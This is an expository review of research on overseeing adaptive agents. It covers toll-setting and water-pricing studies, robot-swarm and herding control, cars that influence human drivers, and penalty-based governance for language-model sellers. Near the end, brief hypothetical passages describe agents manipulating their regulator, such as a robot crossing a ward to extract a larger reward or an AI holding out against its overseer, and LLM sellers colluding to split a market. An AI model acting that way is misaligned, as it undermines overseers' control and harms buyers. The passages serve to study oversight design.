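Most results on payments, surroundings and controlled agents assume that the overseer chooses well. A real overseer may have to find the right toll, or the right place for a signal, by trial and error while the agents are already working. Researchers have tested how well people do this in simulations of traffic, an apartment building and robot swarms. In several of these tests, people did worse when they had more control.

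Shen, Al Khemeiri and colleagues (2017), in *Regulating Highly Automated Robot Ecologies*, ran three studies of people regulating groups of robots that have different owners and share a scarce resource, such as road space. The regulator can't override the robots without their owners' permission, but can change prices, information or infrastructure. Shen and colleagues argue that regulators often lack the knowledge that formal mechanism design requires, and so must experiment in real time. The theory of payments includes algorithms for inferring what agents want from how they respond, but the participants in these studies had to judge this by observation.

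### Tolls for 300 driverless cars

In the first study, 48 students and research staff at the Masdar Institute in Abu Dhabi set tolls on a road network with four junctions and 300 simulated cars. They had 25 minutes to get as many cars as possible through one of the junctions. Traffic on a road 20 cars over capacity moved at about a tenth of its speed at 20 cars under capacity.

Each car repeatedly picked a destination and a route by estimating

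value of arriving − cost of the journey − tolls.

The participants controlled only the tolls and couldn't see the other two terms. On average, junction C was worth more to the cars than the other junctions, enough to offset a toll of about 20 cents, and the participants had to discover this by watching the traffic.

Half of the participants regulated cars that never learned. These cars assumed that every road was clear, so only tolls could make them avoid a traffic jam. The other half regulated cars that updated their estimate of each road's travel time whenever they drove along it.

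Shen and colleagues also varied how much power participants had. With unlimited power, they could set each toll anywhere from $0 to $0.99 and change it as often as they liked. With limited power, they had a budget for changes that started at 30 cents and grew by 0.7 cents a second, enough for a ten-cent change about every 14 seconds. For comparison, the researchers ran the simulation 12 times with each kind of car and no toll changes.

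| Power to change tolls | Cars that didn't learn | Cars that learned |
|---|---|---|
| None | Least traffic of all six conditions | Much more traffic than with non-learning cars |
| Limited | Most traffic of all six conditions | No significant change |
| Unlimited | Less traffic than with limited power | No significant change |

With limited tolls, the non-learning cars went from performing worst to performing best, outperforming the learning cars in every condition. The learning cars needed less help because they could find their own way around traffic jams, but they still had room to improve.

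The study may have been too small to detect an effect of tolls on the learning cars. With 12 participants in each condition, a comparison between two conditions will usually detect only differences of more than about 1.2 standard deviations. Unlimited power did slightly raise the learning cars' average.

### Why unlimited power did worse

In slides presenting the work, Shen and colleagues say they expected greater power to make regulation more effective. They attribute the opposite result to overuse. Participants with unlimited power changed the tolls far more often, and many did so before the cars had finished reacting to the previous change, which made it hard to tell what each change had caused. Participants on a budget had to wait between changes, so they had time to watch how the cars reacted.

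A questionnaire after the game supports this explanation. Among participants with limited power over non-learning cars, eight of 12 correctly answered that the cars weren't learning. With unlimited power, only one of 12 did. Guessing would have produced about six correct answers, so the cars' reactions to constant toll changes probably looked like learning. Nine of 12 participants with limited power identified the cars' favourite junction, compared with seven of 12 with unlimited power, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

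Direct correction makes this mistake less likely. In the takeover studies, a person who turned the wheel saw the car respond at once, whereas a toll takes effect only as cars reach their next decision. Operators of robot swarms also have to wait for their commands to take effect. Walker, Nunnally and colleagues study the benefit of leaving a swarm alone long enough to settle before giving it another command (*Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*).

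Shen and colleagues generalise their explanation into three principles. Learning agents take longer to understand, the regulator needs more power to understand them, and more power leaves the regulator less time to understand them. The first two follow from the regulator's need to predict how agents will react. If agents don't learn, their reaction depends on the current state s and the intervention i, written M(s, i), but if they do learn, it also depends on the history h of earlier interventions, written M(s, h, i). With three possible toll settings, five earlier changes could have produced 3⁵ = 243 different histories. The regulator can learn how agents react after different histories only by trying interventions, which takes power.

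The third principle is the least certain because the study doesn't separate the effect of watching from the effect of restraint. A budget also prevents large swings in tolls, which could send hundreds of cars from one crowded road to another, so it might have improved traffic even if participants learned nothing while they waited. A test that gave people unlimited power but made them pause between changes would help distinguish the two explanations.

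Other research suggests that the best amount of intervention depends on the situation. *Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions* (Roundtree, Cody and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which operators helped a swarm spread out. The swarm needed some direction where there were many obstacles and narrow passages, but too many commands kept its own program from working. In another experiment, operators placed beacons to help a colony of robots choose between sites. Light influence worked well when information about the sites was reliable, but heavy influence worked best when the information was inaccurate or incomplete.

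### Pricing a shared water supply

The second study by Shen and colleagues tested whether the same pattern appeared in a different setting. Forty participants set water prices for an apartment building with eight simulated tenants. The tenants' appliances had a total demand of 300 units of water a day, but the building could supply only 180. Tenants tended to value water most at the beginning and end of the day, when the tank wasn't refilling, so participants had to use prices to save water for those periods.

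Non-learning appliances ran a task whenever the tank held enough water and the task was worth more than the water it used. Learning appliances shifted the tenant's schedule to times when they predicted water would be cheap and available. Participants could make up to three small price changes a day with limited power, and as many as they liked with unlimited power. The game lasted 30 simulated days, and Shen and colleagues compared the tenants' total benefit over the last five.

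With non-learning appliances, limited power again did better than no power (p = 0.037) or unlimited power (p < 0.001). With learning appliances, any regulation left tenants worse off than no price changes (p < 0.001). This failure was more serious than the one in the toll study, where regulating the learning cars had no clear effect. It also came after participants had 25 days to practise.

When learning, the appliances assumed that each period's price would be the same tomorrow as today, which may help explain the harm. Suppose a participant raised the evening price after a day of heavy evening use. The appliances would move tasks to a cheaper period the next day, but if the participant had changed the prices again by then, the new schedule would be out of date. Shen and colleagues don't test this explanation, but it fits their first principle.

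### Warnings about congestion

The third study repeated the toll experiment with a warning system, because a regulator who struggles to predict the cars might do better with software that predicts them. The study had 48 participants, 12 in each condition. The system simulated the network 20 seconds ahead and was right about 80% of the time. It coloured a road yellow if it predicted the road would be at least 75% full, and red if it predicted the number of cars would exceed the road's capacity.

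The warnings made little difference in three of the four conditions. In the fourth, with non-learning cars and limited power, they reduced the flow of traffic (p = 0.019). This was the condition where participants had done best without help.

| Cars and toll power | Named the cars' favourite junction, without warnings | Named it, with warnings | Knew whether the cars were learning, without warnings | Knew it, with warnings |
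|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-learning, limited | 9 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| Non-learning, unlimited | 7 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
| Learning, limited | 6 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| Learning, unlimited | 5 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 8 of 12 |

Shen and colleagues suggest that some participants relied on the warnings instead of learning how the cars behaved. They then knew where congestion was coming but not how to prevent it. Only three of the 12 participants in the affected condition identified the cars' favourite junction, the number expected from guessing among four junctions.

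This is a plausible explanation of one result, but not good evidence that warnings generally reduce understanding. Across all four conditions, participants with warnings did worse at naming the favourite junction (20 of 48, compared with 27) but slightly better at judging whether the cars were learning (26 of 48, compared with 22). The participants without warnings came from the first study, so the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the two versions. With four conditions to compare, a strict correction for multiple tests would also require a p-value below 0.0125.

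Shen and colleagues conclude that support tools should help regulators understand the agents or decide when to stop and watch. They also suggest that designers consider simpler algorithms or ones whose workings regulators can see. That may be possible for a city licensing driverless cars, but someone overseeing another firm's agents usually can't choose how those agents learn.

### Selecting robots or placing beacons

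The toll and water studies didn't test direct control, so they can't show whether people would have done better by commanding the cars or appliances themselves. Researchers have compared direct and indirect control using robot swarms, which are large groups of simple robots that mostly react to what is near them. *Towards Human Control of Robot Swarms* (Kolling, Nunnally and Lewis, 2012) first reported the experiment, which had 32 participants, and *Human-Swarm Interaction* (Kolling, Sycara and colleagues, 2013) analysed it at greater length.

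Participants guided between 50 and 200 simulated robots, which collected information from people who appeared at random places on a map. Each person's information gradually lost value while no robot was close enough to collect it. After 25 minutes of training, participants completed seven five-minute missions. Each participant used one of two methods:

- With selection, they drew a rectangle around some robots and gave them one of seven instructions, such as stopping or heading for a particular place. The robots kept following it as they moved around.
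- With beacons, they attached one of the same instructions to a place. Any robot that came within range followed the instruction of the nearest beacon until it left or the participant removed the beacon.

Selection lets people correct the robots directly, while beacons change what the robots encounter. These beacons were unusually powerful signals because the robots always obeyed them. The experiment therefore tests how well people can place signals, but not whether agents will follow them.

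The table gives the average share of the available information that each method collected. The last column shows the results of a program designed for this task, which spread the robots out and sent up to ten of them to each person they found. The results for each map are for 100 robots, and the results for each swarm size combine the cluttered and structured maps.

| Setting | Selection | Beacons | Program |
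|---|---|---|---|
| Open map | 49% | 38% | 75% |
| Two rooms | 38% | 33% | 51% |
| Cluttered map | 36% | 31% | 60% |
| Structured map, with rooms and corridors | 35% | 30% | 40% |
| Cluttered and structured map, unknown to participants | 37% | 34% | 61% |
| 50 robots | 37% | 39% | 50% |
| 100 robots | 36% | 30% | 50% |
| 150 robots | 28% | 26% | 49% |
| 200 robots | 31% | 27% | 51% |

With 100 robots, selection beat beacons on every map, with an average score 24% higher (779 points compared with 627). Obstacles lowered both scores but did not widen the gap. It was largest on the open map, though the differences between maps were not statistically significant.

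Beacons scored slightly higher than selection only in the smallest swarm. Each additional robot reduced the average score by about 0.8 points with selection and 1.5 points with beacons. Larger swarms had weaker robots to keep their total ability about the same, and the program's steady results across swarm sizes suggest that this worked. The decline must therefore come mostly from the difficulty of directing more robots. It is less certain that this difficulty is greater with beacons, because a combined test found no significant interaction between control method and swarm size.

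Beacons may have done worse because mistakes with them affected more robots. Records of participants' actions show that an average instruction affected 30 robots with beacons and 10 with selection. Beacon users gave fewer instructions (39 per mission, compared with 56) but caused more than twice as many changes in robots' behaviour. Participants whose beacons affected more robots tended to score lower. A badly placed beacon misdirects every robot that passes until somebody removes it, whereas a bad selection affects only the robots inside the rectangle.

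Giving more instructions also seemed to help with selection but not with beacons. In swarms of 200 robots, the correlation between the number of instructions and the score was 0.79 with selection and 0.09 with beacons. Kolling and colleagues suspect that beacons require more training, and that people who learned to place them strategically could control large swarms with little effort. Their only test of experienced users included only two people, who had helped to build the system. Selection did better in six of the seven missions in that test, and beacons did better in the one with 150 robots.

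### Where later summaries differ from the data

Some later papers describe these results in ways that the data don't support. Roundtree and colleagues state that beacons became more advantageous as swarms grew, because they needed less operator influence. Beacon users did give fewer instructions, but the scores showed the opposite trend. The claim probably comes from the abstract of the 2012 report, which mentions that beacons could potentially scale to larger swarms. In the report's conclusion, however, Kolling and colleagues present this as a conjecture that future work might confirm "despite our current results showing the opposite".

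*Mixed-Granularity Human-Swarm Interaction* (Patel, Xu and Pinciroli, 2019) summarises the same work as showing that changing the environment is less effective than controlling robots, especially with clutter and many robots. The overall result is correct, and the averages suggest a larger gap between the two methods with many robots, but the gap didn't widen with clutter.

Patel and colleagues also ran their own experiment, which appears to favour indirect control. Ten people used a tablet to make a team of real robots move an object into a marked area. In one task, they could only control up to four robots individually. In the other, they could also drag a picture of the object to its destination and let the robots work out how to move it. The median number of interactions was 52 in the first task and one in the second, and participants found the second less mentally demanding.

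The second task allowed both kinds of control, so the experiment didn't test environmental control alone. Dragging the picture also gives obedient robots a new goal, which is closer to instructing them than to changing their surroundings, for example by locking a door. Much of the saving came from an existing program for surrounding and pushing an object. People using beacons had no such program for their task, so the two experiments don't really conflict.

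In a more recent study, *Designing Effective Human-Swarm Interaction Interfaces* (Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues, 2025), 31 people used both kinds of control to guide 20 simulated robots to a target past hazards that could disable them. Participants could mark a hazardous area, which the robots then avoided, or swipe to push nearby robots in some direction. In about two-thirds of the tasks, more than half of the robots reached the target, and in 94%, more than half were still working at the end. No group had only one of the tools, so it is impossible to tell how much the marking contributed.

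### Steering a flock through a helper robot

Some groups don't accept commands. Airport staff can't instruct a flock of birds to leave a runway, but they might be able to send a robot that the birds avoid. The robot would then be a controlled agent that moves the flock the way a sheepdog moves sheep. In *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper*, Yadav, Jörg and Jain (2026) tested how people should command such a robot.

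Twenty-four participants used a virtual-reality headset to control a helper and herd 25 simulated animals into a pen. Each animal kept its distance from its neighbours, matched their speed and direction, and stayed near the group. It also moved away when the helper came close. Participants had 90 seconds per trial and tried two ways of controlling the helper, each with a tight flock and with a loose one.

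With the joystick, they steered the helper themselves. With the buttons, they chose whether it should circle left, circle right, drive the flock forward or stop, and the software worked out the path. For the "drive" command, the software calculated the helper's target position as

P = C − (R + d)û,

where C is the centre of the flock, R is the distance from there to its farthest member, d is a safety margin and û is the direction from the centre to the pen. If the centre is 20 metres from the pen, R is 5 metres and d is 2 metres, the helper stands 27 metres from the pen, directly behind the flock. The software updated this position as the flock moved.

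| | Joystick | Buttons |
|---|---|---|
| Animals in the pen, out of 25 | About 10 | About 20 |
| Workload, on a 21-point scale | 11.87 | 9.66 |
| Participants who preferred it | 10 | 14 |

The buttons doubled the average score. Both methods worked better with the tight flock, and the buttons' advantage did not depend significantly on how tight the flock was. The buttons also reduced workload, by a smaller but still statistically significant amount.

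This experiment compares two ways of commanding the helper. It doesn't compare direct with indirect control of the flock, because participants couldn't command the animals in either condition. Its main lesson for indirect influence is that a person can do much better when the software already has the skill the job requires. Joystick users had to work out where a sheepdog should stand, while button users only had to decide what it should do next.

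Ten of the 24 participants still preferred the joystick, and one explained that they liked to have control at all times. Fourteen proposed combining the two methods. This could help when the software makes a mistake, such as circling too close to the flock, but it would also let people interfere when they would do better to leave the helper alone, as the toll study suggests some would.

Herding real animals would also be harder, because the simulated field was flat and empty and the software always knew where every animal was. Even then, a single straggler could distort the estimate of the flock's centre, so Yadav and colleagues had the software ignore groups of fewer than three.

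### What carries over to today's agents

The findings about people are the most likely to apply to other systems. Overseers who change a toll before they have seen the effect of the last change will have trouble understanding any agents that take time to respond. The harm from unlimited power appeared in two different simulations, so it is probably not specific to the road network. But both simulations used small groups from one institute, and each person played a single game after brief training. Professional regulators might learn to wait, or use software that limits how often they can intervene.

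The results are much weaker evidence of how today's agents would respond. Every simulated car followed the same few equations and could adapt only by revising its travel times. An agent that runs on a language model may read a toll announcement, consider the reason for the toll and consult its instructions. A fleet may include several models, which their owners can replace at any time. The best toll budget for 300 identical cars therefore does not indicate the right budget for such a fleet.

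Even the distinction between learning and non-learning agents is harder to apply to language models, because a model with a frozen policy can still respond to past tolls if it keeps notes from earlier tasks. An overseer would need to know whether it does. Of the 12 participants with unlimited power over non-learning cars, 11 got a simpler version of that question wrong.

Unlike the participants, today's overseers may be able to test a toll on copies of an agent before introducing it, or use another AI system to predict how the agent will respond. These methods would help overseers much more than a coloured road on a screen, but none of these studies tested them.

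Finally, none of the simulated agents tried to influence the regulator. A delivery robot might do this by continuing to cross a hospital ward until the hospital offers it a larger reward for going around. A regulator who can't tell whether cars are learning about traffic would probably find it even harder to notice that agents are learning about the regulator.

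## Driving studies: what happens when the influenced party adapts

People can adapt in many more ways than the learning cars in the toll study, which could adapt in only one. Several studies have examined how people adapt when an automated car tries to influence them. Most of these studies reverse the roles in oversight, with the car in the overseer's place and a human driver as the target agent. They matter here because the car can't stop the driver, charge a toll or explain what it wants, so the results show how an intelligent target responds to influence exerted only through behaviour on the road.

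### Predicting the driver's best reply

A car that needs to change lanes can nudge into the next lane, and the drivers there will usually slow down to make room. Sadigh, in *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, explains how a car can plan such moves by treating the encounter as a leader-follower game, or Stackelberg game. For every action u that it could take, the car predicts the driver's best reply h*(u). It then picks the action that turns out best once the driver has replied:

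h*(u) = the reply h that maximises R_driver(u, h)

u* = the action u that maximises R_car(u, h*(u)).

Suppose a driver loses 2 points for slowing down and 100 for crashing. The driver does best to pass if the car stays in its own lane and to slow down if the car merges in front, so a car rewarded for slowing traffic will merge.

The car needs an estimate of what the driver values, which Sadigh infers from how people drive in a simulator. The model also assumes that the driver waits to see what the car does. On a real road both act at once, and a driver who accelerates first can force the car to either give way or crash.

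### Influence that wore off

Sagheb, Mun and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, tested what happens when the same person meets such a car repeatedly. They rewarded the simulated car for slowing the driver down and penalised it for collisions. Drivers scored points for making progress, staying on the road and avoiding collisions, so their goals conflicted with the car's on speed but not on collisions.

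Forty-five online participants watched the start of each encounter and chose whether to yield or pass. Ten others drove in person with a steering wheel and pedals. Each participant met the car 12 times on a highway, 12 times at an intersection and 12 times at a roundabout, for a total of 36 trials per person.

The car slowed people down at first. By the last encounter, online participants passed it significantly more often and in-person drivers got significantly further along the road. The roundabout was a partial exception, because online participants rarely yielded there even at the start. Better driving skill probably doesn't explain these changes, since the in-person drivers had practised alone until they reached expert scores and the online participants only chose from a menu. Some people apparently learned to ignore the car, and others learned to anticipate it and steer around it.

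### Making the car harder to predict

The car kept repeating moves that drivers had already seen, so Sagheb and colleagues tried making it less predictable. One version added random noise to its movements, and another was rewarded for following paths unlike its earlier ones. A third was rewarded for keeping the driver unsure whether it was trying to avoid a collision. The researchers measured this uncertainty as entropy, which is 1 bit if the driver thinks both possibilities are equally likely and about 0.47 bits if the driver is 90% sure of one.

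The third version did best in simulation, slowing all five types of simulated driver more than the standard car or the noisy one did. Two of those types were trained to imitate the real drivers in their early and late encounters.

Sagheb and colleagues then tried the idea on 11 people who carried blocks across a room while a drone flew across their path. The standard drone backed away whenever a person came within a fixed distance. The less predictable one switched at random between a shorter distance and a longer one. Over 25 crossings with each, the less predictable drone spent significantly less time in reverse.

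An invented example shows why this could work. Suppose going first saves a person two seconds, and a near miss is as bad as losing 20 seconds. If the drone always backs away, the person gains by going first. If it fails to back away one time in five, going first loses 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 2 = 2.4 seconds on average, so the person waits. The drone then influences the person through fear of being hit, a method few overseers would want to copy.

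The experiment is also weak evidence that unpredictability makes influence last. The standard drone reversed more in the last eight crossings than in the first eight, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.09), so there was no clear fading of influence for unpredictability to prevent. The time a drone spends in reverse also depends on its own rule for backing away, not only on what people do.

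### Modelling how the driver changes

Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, trace the fading to the car's fixed picture of the driver. Their car keeps track of the physical situation s, the driver's current strategy z (such as aggressive or defensive), and the rule φ by which the driver changes strategy. It can see only s and has to infer the other two from how the person drives. Its model of the driver has two parts:

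z_next = g_short(s, car's action, driver's action, z, φ)

φ_next = g_long(s, car's action, driver's action, φ).

Standard methods assume that a driver who slows down after one merge will slow down after every merge. A car that models how the driver adapts can predict that one more merge might turn a patient driver into one who speeds up to stay ahead, so it may hold back now to keep its influence later. Opponent shaping applies the same reasoning to a partner's learning.

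Twenty people drove against the standard car, the noisy car and the full-model car, meeting each one 30 times on a highway and 30 times at an intersection (180 trials per person). All three cars influenced people at first, but the standard and noisy cars lost their effect as drivers found ways round them. After 30 encounters, the full-model car was still slowing people on the highway and crossing ahead of them at the intersection. It had the fewest collisions at the intersection, but about as many as the noisy car on the highway.

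Participants also rated the full-model car as the hardest to predict, so the study can't separate the benefit of foresight from the benefit of surprise, though it does show that random noise isn't enough. The statistical tests seem to treat the 600 trials with each car in each setting as independent observations, although they came from only 20 people, which would make the results look more certain than they are. Each encounter involved only one car and one driver, and the planning problem quickly becomes too large to solve as more people join.

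In one of the earlier simulations, the full-model car had an easier task because the simulated driver switched between two styles, following and leading, and the car's model contained exactly those two. A person who adapts in a way the model leaves out might escape the car's influence.

*Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (Wang, Lyu and Dolan, 2023) improves part of the method under stricter assumptions. In its simulation, a driver who wanted to travel at 25 metres per second was stuck behind an automated car doing 20. When the car only observed the driver, it estimated the driver's preferred speed at 19.9, because it had never seen the driver go faster. When it varied its own driving to provoke reactions, it estimated 23.6. An overseer who watches an agent only while a barrier holds it back could misjudge the agent's preferences in the same way.

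Chari, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *An Optimal Control Framework for Influencing Human Driving Behavior in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic*, go further and derive a guarantee. If the aim is to keep a driver below v_max, they define h = v_max − v_driver and choose the car's movements so that

dh/dt + p·h ≥ 0,

where p is a positive number. With p = 0.2 per second, a driver who is 5 metres per second too fast must be within about 0.7 of the limit ten seconds later. The guarantee holds only if the car knows how the driver reacts and always has a suitable move available. Chari and colleagues tested it only in simulation, as did Wang and colleagues, who assume that a driver's style never changes. The repeated encounters with real drivers suggest that such assumptions won't hold for long.

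### Calming traffic without persuading anyone

Cars can also influence drivers without the drivers knowing it. In dense traffic, one driver brakes slightly, the next reacts late and brakes harder, and the disturbance grows until cars further back stop completely. These stop-and-go waves can form without an accident or obstacle.

*Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (2017) describes three experiments with 21 or 22 cars on a 260-metre single-lane circular track. The researchers controlled one car and asked the other drivers to behave as they would in rush hour. Stop-and-go waves formed in every experiment and died down once the controlled car began to hold a steady speed.

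*A comparison study on the growth pattern of traffic oscillations* (2018) describes an experiment in which a trained driver applied the strategy by hand, without automation. The first wave appeared after 55 seconds, and at 112 seconds the driver began aiming for 6.26 metres per second. That almost exactly matched the average speed of about 6.3 implied by the recorded flow of 1,828 cars an hour. The gap in front of a car driven this way shrinks and grows as the traffic ahead stops and starts, while the cars behind can follow a car moving at a steady speed. When researchers in another experiment raised the controlled car's target to 8 metres per second, it went faster than the traffic and a wave formed again.

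The U.S. Department of Transportation reports that the ring experiments cut fuel use by up to 40% and let up to 15% more cars through, compared with traffic with waves. About one car in 20 was enough to produce these gains.

This works without persuasion because the other drivers keep their distance from the car in front, as they already do. They also have no reason to resist, since smoother traffic lets them brake less and use less fuel, and on a single-lane track they could not overtake. In the studies by Sagheb and colleagues, by contrast, drivers lost points whenever the car succeeded.

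A highway is therefore a harder test. In November 2022, researchers put 100 controlled cars into live traffic on Interstate 24 near Nashville. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents the experiment as an open-road field test, and the project report, *CIRCLES*, estimates that the cars made up at least 2% of the surrounding traffic. The clearest published effect is in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023), which found that just one of these cars, in one of four lanes, reduced both the variation in speed over time and the differences in speed between vehicles.

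It is less clear how much the whole fleet saved, and the abstract of the project report gives no figure. *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026) uses recordings from the same road to reconstruct more than 500,000 trips through stop-and-go traffic. It estimates what smoothing could save rather than measuring what controlled cars saved.

The effect also ends when the control does. *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) notes that the wave on the ring came back after the controlled car returned to ordinary human driving. The other drivers hadn't learned to prevent the wave themselves. The ring experiments lasted seven to ten minutes each, which was too short to show whether drivers would start exploiting a car that always leaves a gap.

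Automated cars can also influence human drivers through route choice. If some automated cars take a longer road, the shorter one has less traffic, and human drivers pick whichever is quicker. Sadigh reports simulations in which average delay fell by a factor of four, although this compares the best outcome with such cars to the worst outcome without them.

Advice, by contrast, depends on the cooperation of the driver who receives it. *Cooperative Advisory Residual Policies for Congestion Mitigation* (Hasan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that tells one driver what speed to hold. In a simulator study with 16 people, it did up to 40% better than other advisory methods on a combined measure of speed and steadiness. The system has to allow for how each driver responds to instructions, but it still doesn't need to persuade the drivers behind.

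### How driver assistance changed the habit of taking turns

Changing what people encounter can also change how they treat each other. In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans* (Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis, 2023), 150 pairs of people remotely drove small robot cars towards each other on a narrow road. Pulling off the road cut a car's speed by 75%, and players earned more the sooner they arrived. Each pair played ten rounds, so they could take turns giving way.

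Suppose a clear run earns 10 points, swerving loses 3 of them and a crash earns nothing. Going straight is best if the other driver swerves, and swerving is best if the other goes straight. Drivers who take turns swerving average 8.5. Now suppose automatic steering swerves both cars at the last moment, which loses each driver only 1 point. Going straight then earns 10 or 9, while swerving by hand always earns 7, so going straight becomes the dominant strategy.

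The experiment compared automatic steering with automatic braking, which stopped the car once and then left the decision to the player. Half of the pairs in the main experiment could also send the messages "Go ahead." and "Thank you!"

| Assistance | Rounds in which one driver gave way, no messages | Rounds spent taking turns, no messages | Rounds spent taking turns, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|
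| None | 34.6% | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Automatic braking | 48.6% | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| Automatic steering | 4.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Both | Similar to braking alone | 5.3% | 5.3% |

Players with automatic steering treated it as part of their environment, much as some learning algorithms treat repeated overrides. They drove faster, and without messages they let the car do the swerving 88% of the time. This made financial sense, since among players who could send messages, those with automatic steering earned about $0.65 a round, compared with $0.56 for those with no assistance.

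The cars with both systems are better evidence that something valuable was lost. Their automatic swerve was slower than swerving by hand, so players would have earned the most by taking turns, but they rarely did, even with messages.

Shirado and colleagues also switched off the automatic steering halfway through for 15 pairs and told the players. The players didn't give way significantly more often in the remaining rounds. Five rounds are too few to show lasting damage, but the result suggests that removing an intervention doesn't immediately restore earlier behaviour. A hospital that installs automatic passing places for its delivery robots should therefore check whether the robots still give way to each other elsewhere.

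### When the speed of adaptation decides who leads

In the leader-follower model, the car leads because its designers say so. Isa, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game*, let the order emerge from play. Participants moved a cursor to keep a circle on the screen as small as possible. The size of the circle was their cost, and it depended on both the cursor's position h and the action m of an AI they couldn't see. The AI kept adjusting its action to lower its own cost c_AI:

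m_next = m − α × ∂c_AI/∂m.

The adaptation rate α determines how far the AI moves at each step. At the highest rate tested, the AI moved straight to its best reply.

When the AI learned slowly, people ended up near the game's Nash equilibrium. When it learned quickly, they did better, ending up near the outcome in which the person leads and the AI follows.

For example, suppose a person sets a dial to h, the AI's best reply is to set its own dial to m = h/2, and the person scores 2m − (h − 1)².

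| Person's move | Score before the AI reacts | Score after the AI reacts |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at 1, with the AI at 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Move from 1 to 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 |

If the AI is slow, the person sees the score drop to 0.75 and goes back to the old setting. If it is fast, the person sees the score rise to 1.25 and keeps the new one.

A second group of participants saw a map of what nearby cursor positions would cost if the AI stayed still. The map moved them towards the Nash equilibrium and raised their costs at an intermediate adaptation rate. Like the congestion warnings in the toll study, it gave people accurate information that could distract them from how the other side would react.

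How fast the AI adapts matters only because of how people learn. Isa and colleagues point out that if the person also followed the slope of their own cost function, treating the AI's action as fixed, the AI's speed wouldn't change where the two settled. Their simulations reproduced the human results by assuming that the person tries two nearby actions and waits to see how the AI responds to each.

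### Influencing an AI that learns faster than its overseer

A human overseer who sets fixed rules for an AI agent is in the same position as the car whose influence wore off. Drivers needed only a dozen encounters in each setting to adapt to the car. An AI agent could adapt in far less time, because its owner can run many copies, let them practise in simulation and share what one learns with the rest. Any influence that depends on the agent misjudging the overseer is likely to fade faster than it did with people.

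But learning doesn't weaken every kind of influence. Drivers escaped the car because escaping earned them points. The hospital's €5 fee makes every ward crossing a loss, so a robot that learns faster will just discover this sooner. An overseer can check a proposed rule by asking what an agent that understood it perfectly would do.

Unpredictability can pass this check if the overseer announces the odds. Suppose the hospital inspects one crossing in five, chosen at random, and charges €25 each time it finds a robot in the ward. Crossing then costs €5 on average. The robot can learn the odds but can't predict the next inspection, as long as the choice is truly random and nothing gives it away. Unlike the drone's method, this works even if everyone is sure of the overseer's aims.

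Modelling how the agent changes is harder for a person to copy. The full-model car used software to track a driver's hidden strategy, and people in the toll study struggled with a much simpler version of that task. An overseer would need similar software that covers the ways an AI agent might change, including a sudden replacement of its model.

The cursor experiment is somewhat encouraging, because a fast-adapting agent gives a patient overseer clear feedback. A hospital that changes its fee once a month can see how the robots behave once they have adjusted to each fee, then keep the fee that works best. This advantage depends on the agent being short-sighted, as the AI in the experiment was. A robot that looks further ahead could hold out for a better offer, which would make the hospital the follower. The full-model car kept influencing people through 30 encounters, even as they adapted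 to it, and an AI agent with a comparable model of its overseer might do the same.

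## Rules and sanctions for groups of language-model agents

Groups of language-model agents can cause harm that nobody asked any single agent to cause. For example, two selling agents may each try to maximise profit and end up dividing a market between them. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) propose in *Institutional AI* to deal with this through public rules, monitoring and penalties that operate outside the agents. A marketplace owner could apply such rules to agents from many firms without knowing which models they run on.

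Their starting point is a grammar for rules that Crawford and Ostrom developed for human institutions. A complete rule states who it applies to, whether they must, may or must not do something, what that is, under what conditions, and what happens otherwise. An instruction in a prompt usually lacks the last part, so it works only if the agent is disposed to follow it. Pierucci and colleagues want to supply the missing "or else" through three components:

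- A governance graph lists the standings an agent can have, such as active or suspended, and the permitted moves between them.
- A manifest is a public, machine-readable file that sets out the rules, triggers and penalties.
- A governance engine applies the manifest. One part, the Oracle, looks for violations in public records, and another, the Controller, imposes the penalties.

If the penalty for breaking a rule is always larger than the most an agent could gain, no agent benefits from breaking the rule on its own. The hospital's €5 fee relies on this reasoning, which requires the agent to care about the penalty but assumes nothing else about its internal workings.

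### One governance graph, step by step

In *Institutional AI*, a companion paper with the same main title, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) built a graph for a simulated market. In each round, two sellers decide how much of each of two products to make, and each product's price falls as the total quantity rises.

Suppose each product's price in dollars is 100 − Q/2, where Q is the total quantity of that product. One seller can make a unit of product A for $40 and a unit of B for $50, and the other has the opposite costs. If they compete, each makes about 47 units of the product it can make for less and 27 of the other, and earns $1,444 a round. If each makes only the product it can make for less, it can sell 60 units at $70 and earn $1,800. Dividing the market therefore earns each seller $356 more a round, at the buyers' expense.

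| Standing | How a seller gets there | Consequence | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Starts here | None | |
| Warning | The Oracle finds signs of collusion | A public notice | The warning expires |
| Fined | The signs persist | A fine of 35%, 75% or 100% of the round's profit, and at least $200 | Clean rounds restore its standing or earn credits that reduce the fine |
| Suspended | Coordination continues despite the fines | No sales for a fixed time, such as five rounds | The suspension expires |

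The Oracle is an ordinary program with no language model. It checks whether the sellers change their quantities in the same direction at once, whether their quantities stay unusually similar, whether one seller dominates a product, and whether a seller concentrates on one product. When a measure crosses its threshold, the Oracle opens a case. The Controller can then make only the moves listed in the manifest, so a seller in good standing can't go straight to suspension.

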